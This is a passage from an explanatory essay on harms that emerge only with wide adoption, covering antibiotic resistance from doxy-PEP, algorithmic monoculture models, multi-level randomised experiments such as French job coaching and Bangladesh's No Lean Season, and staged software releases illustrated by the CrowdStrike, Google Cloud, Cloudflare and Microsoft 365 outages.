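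According to Vanbaelen and colleagues, researchers had warned of this after an earlier trial of a related drug, minocycline. The researchers found that it prevented all gonorrhoea infections with susceptible strains and none with resistant ones, and they advised against using it because wide use would favour the resistant strains. They could not observe wide use in the trial, but they measured the mechanism that would matter if it happened. That is probably the best a trial can do with a harm that depends on adoption, and it only works if somebody has already thought of the mechanism.

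Doxy-PEP also becomes less worthwhile as it makes infections rarer. If a dose prevents 80% of infections and the risk per encounter is 1 in 100, it takes 125 doses to prevent one infection. If the risk falls to 1 in 400, it takes 500. Grad, Mittelstaedt and Peters (2026), in *How do we monitor doxy-PEP impact*, expect the harm from resistance per dose to rise at the same time. They want health authorities to agree in advance on levels of resistance that would trigger a review of the guidelines, since agreeing later, under pressure, would be harder. They also describe a possible benefit to people who don't take the drug. Syphilis has fallen among women in the Seattle area, and fewer infections among the men who take doxy-PEP might be part of the reason.

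Comparing whole regions avoids some of the problems of comparing individuals, but people still mix between regions. In the models in *The role of "spillover" in antibiotic resistance* (2020), if only 1% of contacts are between populations, the measured effect on resistance of changing one population's antibiotic use can shrink by up to half. However, *Assessment of Spillover of Antimicrobial Resistance to Untreated Children 7–12 Years Old* analysed a trial in Niger that gave azithromycin to young children, and found no statistically significant rise in resistance among older, untreated children, although the margin of error included a rise of up to 10.8 percentage points.

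AI-designed antibiotics are at a much earlier stage. *Current State of the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes two from a team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology: NG1, for drug-resistant gonorrhoea, and DN1, which worked against MRSA in mice. The AI systems generated more than 36 million candidate molecules, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Integrated Proteome-Wide Target Prioritization for Drug Discovery against Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria gonorrhoeae*. The researchers tested 24 in the laboratory, and seven killed gonorrhoea bacteria selectively. Another program, *SyntheMol-RL*, designed synthecin, which worked on MRSA-infected wounds in mice.

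These programs search for molecules that kill bacteria, do not poison human cells and, in synthecin's case, dissolve in water. None of those properties shows what happens when millions of people take the drug. A structurally new antibiotic will probably look most effective in early trials, when few bacteria have been exposed to anything like it. Greater potency will not protect it from resistance, because, as Lipsitch and Samore argue, a drug that clears susceptible bacteria more thoroughly gives resistant ones a bigger advantage.

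AI could help by supplying replacement drugs faster than resistance spreads, though each would still need years of trials. It would help less if the replacements were closely related. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization* warns that generative models can produce similar compounds repeatedly. If bacteria that resist one of those compounds also resist the others, the share of people using any of them will matter, and no single manufacturer's sales figures will show that share.

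### A better algorithm that makes everyone worse off

Wide adoption can do harm even when nothing malfunctions and no pathogen evolves. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows this with a model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes, but firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. Welfare is the total value of the two people hired.

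Fresh opinions are valuable in this model. A committee that has hired its top candidate and has a second post to fill can take the runner-up or draw up a new ranking the next day. If the same person comes top again, the committee takes the new runner-up and has lost nothing on average. If somebody else comes top, the committee gets a first choice instead of a second choice, and under many common assumptions about how rankings go wrong, that person is better on average.

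Now suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a firm's own staff. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its staff, because their judgment is independent of the algorithm's. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm does equally well with either. At that point the firm loses nothing by switching to its staff, and it gains if its rival switches too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore do better if both used their staff. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the total value of the people hired is still lower than if both had used their staff. Game theorists call this a Braess paradox, after the discovery that adding a road to a network can slow down every driver.

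In the notation above, *Y*(1, *s*) is greater than *Y*(0, *s*) whatever the rival does, but *Y*(1, 1) is less than *Y*(0, 0). A study comparing users of the algorithm with non-users would find better outcomes for users at every level of adoption, and each firm would be right to buy it.

The effect is usually small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, a shared algorithm can lower welfare by about 4%. In a case with three firms, average value falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model of ranking errors, a shared algorithm does no harm. Small losses are hard to notice because no crash or scandal draws attention to them.

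Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose freely among any number of shared and private rankings, total welfare is at least half of the best achievable. (Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper.) They call the result reassuring, but it is less so for safety, because the proof needs two assumptions that a dangerous product may violate. The first is that no candidate has a negative value, whereas a harmful drug is worse than no drug. The second is that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, whereas a tool with a shared flaw reliably gets some cases wrong. They show that if rankings violate this second condition badly enough, the losses have no limit.

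### How much of the defence of monoculture applies to safety

Raghavan has since concluded, with Hedden, that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). They mainly dispute the claim that a shared hiring algorithm locks some people out of every job. They answer that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one may change which ten.

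This argument does not apply to safety failures. It works because the number of jobs is fixed and nobody can hold two, whereas the number of computer crashes or poisonings is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that exclusivity matters, and give film awards as a counterexample, since every jury could give its prize to the same actor. They leave medicine to future work. They mention crop failure, the classic example of harm from monoculture, but do not assess simultaneous failure as an objection.

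Exclusivity does apply to drug discovery, they suggest, since only one company can patent a given compound. Companies using the same AI would therefore develop different compounds instead of all pursuing its top choice. That seems right but incomplete. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, firms cannot hire the same person either, and the harm arises because they choose from the same ranked list. If an AI system underestimates some kind of liver damage, companies could develop ten different compounds from its list and find the same problem in several of them.

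The critics' worries about effort and gaming are not very relevant to safety. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can reward real improvement as well as tricks, depending on its design. Their discussion of information is more relevant. They accept that many independent judgements usually beat one, but a single system can pool those judgements. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared algorithm that averaged every firm's estimate chose the best people. Separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst.

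Pooling can make a design safer too, but it lowers *p* and leaves *r* high. Suppose 1,000 firms could each run a different program with an independent 1% chance of failure a year, or all run one pooled program with a 0.1% chance. Pooling cuts the expected number of failures from ten a year to one. Expected damage is then ten times lower if damage is proportional to the number of failures, but about nine times higher if damage grows with the square of that number, because the pooled program fails at every firm at once. The square is only an illustration, but damage often does grow faster than the number of failures. For example, a hospital whose records system is down can send patients to the next hospital, but not if that hospital runs the same system and is down too.

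Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the losses, since a firm that looks for new information can find good candidates its rivals have missed. This incentive is weaker for safety. A firm that pays extra for an unusual system sees no benefit until the common one fails, and much of the harm from that failure may fall on other people.

Hedden and Raghavan regard a failure to explore as perhaps the most compelling objection to everyone following the same recommendation. An option that did badly in its first few uses by bad luck may never get another chance. They prove that, over a long enough time, separate groups that don't share information identify the better of two options more often than one group that shares everything. Medicine fits this model better than hiring does, because any number of doctors can prescribe the same drug. If AI advice steers them all to one drug, evidence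 about a safer rival may stop accumulating, and there may no longer be comparable patients on other treatments who could reveal the favoured drug's hidden harms. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a little randomness, or some variety in what people want, can restore enough exploration. Doctors and patients do differ, so this may well be true of many drugs.

Monoculture has one clear advantage for detection. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination is easier to find when one algorithm makes every decision, and the same should hold for rare harms. In the earlier example of a harmful product gaining 5,000 users a week, the five cases needed for an alarm take ten weeks to appear. If ten equally harmful products split those users evenly, each takes a hundred weeks to produce five cases. Pooling the reports would bring the wait back to ten weeks, but investigators would first have to know that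 the ten products had a common origin.

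## Randomised experiments that measure effects at different levels of adoption

To find out what happens as adoption spreads, which a small pilot cannot show, researchers can create several levels of adoption in separate towns, schools or markets and compare them. People designed all the programmes in the experiments below, but the same methods would work for a policy that an AI system designed.

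### The two-stage design

Suppose a government wants to test job coaching in 200 towns. It first randomly assigns each town the share of job seekers who will be offered coaching: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. It then randomly selects which job seekers in each town get the offer. Because both steps are random, towns where many people are offered coaching should otherwise resemble towns where nobody is, and job seekers who are offered coaching should otherwise resemble those in the same town who are not.

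In 2008 the statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects that such an experiment can measure. As before, *Y*(1, *s*) and *Y*(0, *s*) are the average outcomes of adopters and non-adopters where a share *s* has adopted.

| Effect | Comparison | Job coaching, half the town coached | Cholera vaccine, 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Adopters and non-adopters in the same place: *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, *s*) | 80 points more employment | 1.30 fewer cases |
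| Spillover | Non-adopters there and in a place without adoption: *Y*(0, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0) | 40 points less | 2.81 fewer |
| Total | Adopters there and non-adopters in a place without adoption: *Y*(1, *s*) − *Y*(0, 0) | 40 points more | 4.11 fewer |
| Overall | Everyone in the two places | No change | 2.37 fewer |

The coaching column uses the imaginary town with 100 job seekers and 40 vacancies. The cholera column uses a hypothetical trial by Hudgens and Halloran, which *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) reproduces. The cholera figures are cases per 1,000 people and compare 50% coverage with 30% coverage, not with zero.

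In both columns, the direct and spillover effects add up to the total effect. An ordinary trial measures only the direct effect, which overstates the benefit of the coaching but understates that of the vaccine. In the cholera trial, the direct effect is less than a third of the protection that vaccinated people get, because vaccination also protects their unvaccinated neighbours.

Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, give deworming as an extreme example. Where worms are common, people who take the pills soon catch worms again from those who don't. Treated and untreated people are then about equally infected at every level of treatment, even though treating nearly everyone would reduce infection.

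The design depends on towns not affecting one another. A second, convenient assumption is that only the share of adopters matters, not which people adopt. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) explains that without the second assumption, researchers can estimate the effects but have no valid way to calculate the margin of error.

Baird and colleagues prove that varying the share also makes the estimate of the programme's average effect less precise, and that the loss grows the more one learns from the experiment about how effects change with adoption. To measure the change between two levels of adoption, they recommend two shares equally far above and below one half. The best pair is about 15% and 85% if outcomes within a town are uncorrelated, and further apart if they are correlated.

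### Job coaching in France

Two-stage trials are rare, according to *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program*. But Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, ran one on job coaching in 235 areas of France. They sorted the areas into 47 groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area each to offer coaching to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of eligible job seekers. Eligible job seekers were under 30, had at least two years of higher education and had gone six months or more without steady work. Private agencies did the coaching and earned most of their fee only if a client found a job lasting at least six months and stayed in work.

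The main results come from a survey eight months later and cover 11,806 people who did not report having a job when the draw took place. In areas with some coaching, those who got an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those who did not. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But people without an offer in these areas were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no coaching. An offer therefore raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points compared with having no coaching in the area, too little to distinguish from zero.

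Only about 35% of people offered coaching took it up, so the effect on those who were coached was larger than the average effect across everyone offered it. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 people coached, 36 had a stable job because of it, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 uncoached people around them missed out on one. The researchers do not take this net loss of 12 jobs literally, because the margin of error includes zero. Without the coaching-free areas, they would have counted 57 extra jobs per 1,000 people coached and no losses, and concluded that €100,000 of extra spending gets 9.7 more people into work. After a year, coached people no longer had an advantage over their uncoached neighbours.

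The evidence that other job seekers lost out is only suggestive. The 2.1-point loss is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It appears among men but not women, which Crépon and colleagues had not expected and could not fully explain. But their model predicts bigger losses where jobs are scarce, and the loss did reach 7.7 points among job seekers in high-unemployment areas during the 2008 recession.

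The experiment could not show whether the losses grow as more people get coaching. Eligible graduates were on average 19% of young job seekers, and about a third of those offered coaching enrolled. So even in the "100%" areas, only about 7% of young job seekers had coaching. Extending the programme to every young job seeker would go far beyond what the experiment tested.

### Switching whole places at once

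In a *cluster trial*, researchers randomly assign whole towns, schools or hospitals to adopt completely or not at all. This directly measures *Y*(1, 1) − *Y*(0, 0), the effect of a general rollout. It cannot separate the direct effect from the spillover, because no place contains both adopters and non-adopters. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes the usual assumption in such trials, *partial interference*, which is that people may affect others in their own cluster but nobody outside it.

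A cluster trial with few clusters can provide only weak evidence. Suppose three of six neighbourhoods, chosen at random, adopt a programme and all three then do worse than the other three. There are 20 ways to choose three neighbourhoods from six, so chance alone would produce this result one time in 20.

In a *stepped-wedge trial*, every place starts without the programme, and places then adopt it in a random order. This suits governments that intend to give the programme to everyone but cannot start everywhere at once. *Trusted residents and housing assistance to decrease violence exposure in New Haven* describes a stepped-wedge trial of housing help meant to reduce gun violence. In August 2022 the programme's community board drew the names of six neighbourhoods from a box. If one neighbourhood starts at each step, there are 720 possible orders, so a striking pattern is harder to attribute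 to chance than in the cluster trial.

In a staggered rollout, it is harder than in a cluster trial to separate the programme's effects from other changes over time. Later months have more adopters, so a recession halfway through can look like a harm of the programme. Researchers correct for this by comparing places within the same month, but this works only if outside events affect all the places in the same way. Delayed harms are a bigger problem, because once the last place has adopted, there is nobody left to compare with. If the rollout takes a year and the harm takes two years to appear, every neighbourhood will have the programme before the first case.

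A *switchback experiment* needs only one market. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use it to test pricing and matching rules, which affect all the drivers and customers in a city at the same time. The company turns the new rule on for the whole city in some periods and off in others, in random order, and compares the two kinds of period. Everyone in the city has the same rule at any moment, so the measured effect includes spillovers between drivers. AI-designed market rules suit this kind of test because a company can change them in seconds.

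Switchbacks rely on one period not affecting the next. Suppose a company changes its pricing rule every hour, but drivers take half an hour to move in response to the new prices. If the rule strictly alternates between on and off, each hour is half old behaviour and half new, so the measured effect is zero. With random switching, the previous hour had the same rule half the time, so the measured effect is on average half the true effect. The company can avoid this by discarding the first half hour of each period, but only if it knows how long the adjustment takes.

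Longer periods reduce the problem but leave fewer periods to compare. No period length helps with an effect that builds up over years or that nobody can reverse. For example, a city cannot turn off antibiotic resistance between one period and the next.

### Why programmes do worse when they grow

Programmes often look worse after a government or charity expands them. Wide adoption may itself reduce the benefit, but the early results may also have been exaggerated, or staff may be delivering the larger programme less well. To show that adoption is responsible, researchers have to vary the share of people who adopt the programme while keeping the programme and its delivery the same.

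*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) examines nudges, which are small changes such as a reminder or a clearer letter. It covers 126 trials involving 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. These nudges raised the share of people doing what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges published in academic journals. Exaggerated results explain most of the difference.

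DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication accounts for about 70% of the gap, and that differences between the nudges account for most of the rest. Selective publication exaggerates effects more when trials are small. If a nudge adds 1.4 points and a trial measures it with a standard error of 3 points, only an estimate of about 5.9 or more will be statistically significant. If journals print only significant gains, readers will see an effect at least four times too large. When DellaVigna and Linos checked, 16 of the 126 trials had become academic papers. The comparison gives no evidence that nudges stop working when more people receive them. But it matters for AI-designed policy, because a model that learned about nudges from journals would predict much larger effects than governments get.

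*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that randomised who provided extra teachers to state primary schools. The teachers were on fixed-term contracts, so their employers could in principle decline to renew them if they taught badly. Of 192 schools, 64 got a teacher through the charity World Vision, 64 got one through the government on the same terms, and 64 got none. Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in schools where the charity provided the teacher, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In schools where the government provided the teacher, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

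Some of the difference may come from weaker delivery, since the government made fewer monitoring visits and paid salaries later. But Bold and colleagues also found signs of a political reaction. During the experiment, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide, and the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. Teachers who expected permanent jobs had less reason to fear losing their contracts. If this explanation is right, the programme failed partly because it was large, since a few dozen contract teachers would be very unlikely to provoke a national union. The experiment can't confirm this, because it randomised who employed the teachers but not how many were hired nationwide.

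No Lean Season, a programme in northern Bangladesh, offered poor rural households an interest-free loan of about $12, enough for a bus fare and a few nights' lodging, so that someone could look for work elsewhere in the hungry months before the harvest. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023), an early draft, compares the programme's pilots with its expansion. In the 2014 pilot, the offer raised migration by 25 percentage points in villages where 14% of eligible households received it, and by 40 points where 70% did. Migrants seemed to make it easier for their neighbours to go too.

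This suggested that a bigger programme would do even better. In 2017 the programme expanded to about 158,000 eligible households and made offers to every eligible household in the chosen villages. Migration in the original districts rose by only 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In 2018 it rose by 12 percentage points in the original districts and not at all in the new ones.

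One possible explanation was that too many migrants were now competing for the same jobs. Mitchell and colleagues had designed the expansion to test this. They randomly chose which branches of a local lender would offer the loans. Around each of those branches, they selected a group of neighbouring villages and offered loans in all of them except one in the middle. If migrants were crowding one another out, fewer people should have left these middle villages than left villages far from any offers, but slightly more did. The programme reached about 5% of the region's rural households, so crowding out could still occur if the programme were much larger.

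Mitchell and colleagues instead blame how the programme was delivered. The lender judged its loan officers by the number of loans they made, and the easiest customers were people who already planned to migrate. In 2018, only just over half of households in villages where loans were offered remembered getting an offer. The problem would not have been visible in the programme's own records, which show about 41% of eligible households migrating with a loan in 2018, the same as in the successful 2008 pilot. It took a comparison with villages that had no loans to show that many of these people would have migrated anyway.

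The loans also affected people who had not taken one. In the 2014 pilot, so many labourers left that farm employers at home had to pay higher wages and made less profit, while food prices rose by 2.7%. Most of this was a transfer of money from employers to poor workers, which many people would consider a benefit, but a survey of borrowers alone would have missed it.

Evidence Action ended the programme in 2019. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, the charity cited the 2017 results and its break with its local partner over bribery allegations that investigators could not corroborate. It also described an accident in January 2019, when an overloaded truck fell on a shelter where brick kiln workers were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five of the dead came from households in the programme, and four of those were aged 15 to 17, although the programme's rules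 required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action found no sign in three trials that the programme had increased underage migration. But trials designed to measure migration and income are far too small to measure a change in the risk of something as rare as a death at work.

### Too few places, too little time and leaky borders

Adding people to an experiment cannot make up for having few towns. The formula of Baird and colleagues implies that, even with millions of people in each town, the standard error of the overall effect never falls below 2 × √(*rV*/*C*), where *V* is the variance of the outcome, *r* is the correlation between two people in the same town, and *C* is the number of towns, half with the programme and half without. If the outcome is having a job and 40% of people have one, *V* is 0.24. With a correlation of only 0.02 and 20 towns, the smallest change that the experiment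 has an 80% chance of detecting is about 9 percentage points. With 200 towns, it is just under 3 points.

Even an experiment with 200 towns may test a shared flaw only once. If an AI-designed benefits rule goes wrong only when inflation passes 10%, and inflation stays low during the experiment, the flaw won't show up in any of the towns. Trying the rule in different years or economies, or testing it on made-up data with high inflation, would be more informative.

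Experiments on adoption also tend to be short, although the effects can be slow to develop. French employers might eventually create more jobs if coaching makes workers easier to find, but eight months is too short a time to tell. Harms can develop just as slowly. In southern California, doxy-PEP lost its measured effect on gonorrhoea after more than two years of general use, so a one-year experiment that varied its use from city to city could have missed most of the decline in effectiveness.

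Spillovers into comparison areas usually make an adoption-dependent harm look smaller than it is. If coaching in one town lowers employment among uncoached people there by 2 percentage points, and lowers employment in a nearby town without coaching by 1 point, comparing the towns shows a loss of only 1 point. Crépon and colleagues considered this risk. Only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move to get it, and the results held when they left out the region around Lille, where the areas border one another. They had no suitable data to measure losses among job seekers who were ineligible for the programme.

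Using larger clusters puts fewer people near a border but leaves fewer clusters to compare. For a system that every bank uses to pay every other bank, the only cluster large enough is the whole banking system, and no regulator would agree to switch the payment system on and off at random.

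## Staged software releases: what incident reports show

A software company can look for faults through a staged rollout, although it cannot run a cluster trial on all the world's computers. It releases a change to successively larger groups and checks for problems before each expansion. With luck, the company catches a fault after it has stopped a thousand machines rather than a million.

AI-written code goes through the same release systems as code that people write, so weaknesses in those systems affect both. CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare have published unusually detailed accounts of faults that got past their checks. None of the three blames AI-written code.

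### How the stages work

Engineers call the first group to receive a change the *canary*, after the birds miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. If the change causes no problems there, engineers release it to wider groups, or *rings*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a "bake-in time" after each ring, during which the company collects data on how customers' machines are running. If the data show problems, engineers *roll back* the change, restoring the previous version.

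Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, releases its software first to its own employees, then to customers on free plans, and then to a rising percentage of all customers. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team decides in advance which measurements will count as failure, how long to wait at each step and what to do if a step fails. The system can then roll back a bad release automatically.

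A *feature flag* is a switch inside a program that turns a new feature on or off for chosen users. A company can install the new code everywhere with the flag off, then turn the flag on for one group of users at a time. If something goes wrong, turning the flag off is usually much faster than reinstalling the old version.

These checks can only detect a fault that stands out from a service's usual errors. Suppose the canary handles a million requests, and one request in 1,000 normally fails. About 1,000 failures are expected, with a standard deviation of about 32, so an alarm set three standard deviations above the expected number goes off at about 1,095. A fault that breaks one request in 100,000 adds ten failures, far too few to notice. If the whole service handles a billion requests a day, the same fault will break 10,000 requests a day after the full release.

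A more sensitive alarm would catch smaller faults but stop harmless releases more often. If a company watches 50 independent measurements, each with an alarm at three standard deviations, about one harmless release in 15 will set off at least one alarm. Cloudflare lets teams accept more or fewer false alarms depending on the service.

Employees and free customers may also never use a feature that large companies depend on, so a fault in that feature will not show up until the release reaches those companies.

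### CrowdStrike: an update without stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 one of its updates crashed about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines, hospitals and banks.

The company had a staged release system, but this update did not go through it. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions of the main program went to employees, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But files of detection rules, which describe suspicious behaviour for the program to look for, went to all customers at once to allow a quick response to new attacks. A customer who had stayed a version behind could therefore still receive the faulty file.

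The underlying mistake was almost five months old. In February 2024 CrowdStrike had introduced a type of rule with 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. A rule compares each input with a pattern. The early rules all had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the program never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases used the wildcard too. The new rule type passed a stress test in March, and four such rules then ran on customers' machines without trouble.

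On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which checked the 21st input for a specific pattern. The program supplied no 21st input, and when it tried to read one, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's validation software had approved the rule because it was also written as if the program supplied 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but somebody had to delete it by hand from many of those that had crashed. Ten days after the crash, the number of machines online was about 99% of normal.

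Even a short staged release would have prevented most of the damage. The fault appeared quickly on practically every machine that received the file, so releasing it to 1,000 machines first would have revealed the problem within minutes. The four earlier rules were much weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because they all tested the 21st input in the same way. CrowdStrike now releases its rules in stages and lets customers decide when to install them.

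### Google Cloud: staged code and unstaged data

Google released its faulty code in stages. Its incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, concerns Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's limits. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new kind of limit check and rolled out the code region by region. Nothing went wrong during the rollout, because the faulty part could run only after somebody entered a policy that used the new check, and nobody had yet done so.

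Two weeks later, somebody added a policy that contained blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so it crashed worldwide, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had an emergency off switch, which they applied everywhere within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but one of the largest, in the central United States, took up to two hours and 40 minutes. So many copies of Service Control restarted there at once that they overloaded the database they all needed to read.

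The usual remedy is to make each copy wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure. If 10,000 copies query a database within one second, the load is 300 times what it would be if they spread their queries over five minutes. Service Control had no such delay. A single copy can restart at any time without trouble, so the overload was an adoption-dependent harm that a test on a few machines would not have revealed.

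Google says that a feature flag would have exposed the original fault in testing. That seems right only if someone had also entered a policy with blank fields while the flag was on for a small group. Otherwise Google could have turned the flag on region by region, as it had installed the code, without finding the fault. Google's other main remedy, spreading policy data gradually as well, addresses what happened more directly.

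The outage also disrupted the tools for detecting and reporting it. Google's public status page ran on the failing systems, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud too. Even to monitoring outside Google Cloud, a single shared flaw can look like several unrelated problems. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found that identical requests to the fitness service Fitbit succeeded in some regions and failed in others, while the music service Spotify returned several different errors.

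### Cloudflare: configuration that bypassed the stages

Cloudflare had two large outages within three weeks in late 2025. Each began with a change to *configuration*, the settings and data that control how a program behaves. Cloudflare released its software in stages, but configuration reached its whole network within seconds.

Cloudflare (2025) reports that its outage on 18 November began when engineers changed who could see certain database tables, which caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query produced a file that Cloudflare's software uses to distinguish human visitors from automated ones. The file normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, and the software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the list past 200, and the software that carries customers' traffic failed.

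Engineers were updating the database gradually, which made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the system queried the database to generate a new file and sent it to the entire network. When the query ran on an updated part of the database, it produced a bad file, and the network failed until a good one replaced it. A gradual change normally limits harm to a small share of users, but this one harmed most users intermittently. The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to fail on the same day. The main traffic was largely back to normal by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

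On 5 December Cloudflare was releasing a change in stages to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off through a configuration system that reached every server at once. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the off switch had never been used on this kind of rule, and using it exposed a coding error that had gone unnoticed for many years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

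Cloudflare had promised after the November outage to release configuration in stages, but it had not finished the work by December. It announced in 2026 that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone packages configuration changes, releases them gradually and rolls them back if measurements get worse. If a program receives a file it cannot read, it now keeps using the last good one where possible. If there is none, each service has a rule for whether to continue with reduced functions or stop. For a security company, continuing may mean letting traffic through unchecked.

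Cloudflare has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Its engineers now have backup ways into 18 key services in case an outage locks them out, and more than 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. AI systems review all of the company's code against written rules, many based on past incidents, and flag violations for people to check.

Cloudflare says these coding rules would have stopped both outages. That is plausible, but we would expect rules written after two failures to cover them. Releasing configuration in stages is probably the more valuable change, because it can limit the damage from a mistake nobody has thought to write a rule about.

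### Faults that stages miss

A staged release works well against a fault that acts quickly, affects something the company measures and is triggered within the small group that receives the release first. In the CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare incidents, the trigger was a file, a policy or a setting that reached everyone at once. Releasing the code more slowly would have achieved little, but sending the trigger to a small group first would have exposed each fault.

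An outage of Microsoft 365, the company's email and office service, in November 2026 was a harder case.

| Incident | How long the faulty code had been in use | What set off the fault | Could a small first group have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Almost five months | A rule that used the 21st input | Yes, within minutes of receiving the rule |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Two weeks | A policy with blank fields | Yes, if only that group had received the policy |
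| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Not stated | An oversized file | Yes, if only that group had received the file |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Many years | An off switch applied to a new kind of rule | Yes, if the switch had worked on that group first |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | More than three months | Heavy traffic on reduced capacity | Only if its servers were under unusually heavy load |

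The fault came from a July update to the servers that direct Microsoft 365 traffic. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that the update had passed load tests and had run worldwide without problems for more than three months. But under heavy load, it made tasks inside a server compete for the same resource until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores, and the load tests had focused on older, weaker machines.

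According to Microsoft's final report (2026), on 12 November maintenance had reduced capacity and traffic from the meeting service Teams had moved onto the servers that handle email, while North American use was at its daily peak. The servers could normally have coped with this combination, but when one stopped responding, its traffic moved to the others, which then failed in the same way.

If a share *f* of the servers is down and total traffic stays the same, each remaining server carries 1/(1 − *f*) times its normal load. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, the service had lost roughly 14% of its capacity before the collapse, enough to add about 16% to the load on the remaining servers. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, which would have left the others with at least five times their normal load. If only 1% of the servers had been running the July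 update and all of them had failed, the load on the others would have risen by about 1%, which they could have absorbed.

Microsoft's rollback system and feature flags could not quickly undo a change from several months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update. Restarted servers failed again as soon as the waiting traffic reached them. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted almost a day.

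A company can look for faults of this kind by sending more traffic than normal to a small group of servers, on every type of hardware it uses. It can also shut down some servers and watch how the rest perform. Waiting longer between rings is less useful, since three months of ordinary traffic didn't reveal Microsoft's fault.

Delayed faults get past the stages by appearing after the last one has ended. No company would hold back a release for 248 days to find a counter that overflows after that long, like the one in the Boeing 787. Other faults go unnoticed because nothing crashes. If a payroll program underpays part-time workers by a few pounds a month, every server stays healthy and every request succeeds. The canary group may include thousands of underpaid workers, but the company learns of the fault only if somebody checks the payslips.

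AI could make staged releases harder to interpret by increasing the number of changes. Cloudflare released new versions of a single system more than 50 times in one week in 2026. If each release needed a day of observation, about seven would be under observation at any moment. If errors rose, engineers would have to work out which of the seven was responsible, or whether two conflicted. A company that ships five times as many changes must observe five times as many at once, shorten the observation period, or combine changes into larger releases whose problems are harder to diagnose.

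### Amazon's outages and AI-assisted changes

Amazon's shopping site had a series of outages in early 2026, including one in March that lasted nearly six hours. Customers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts. Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment.

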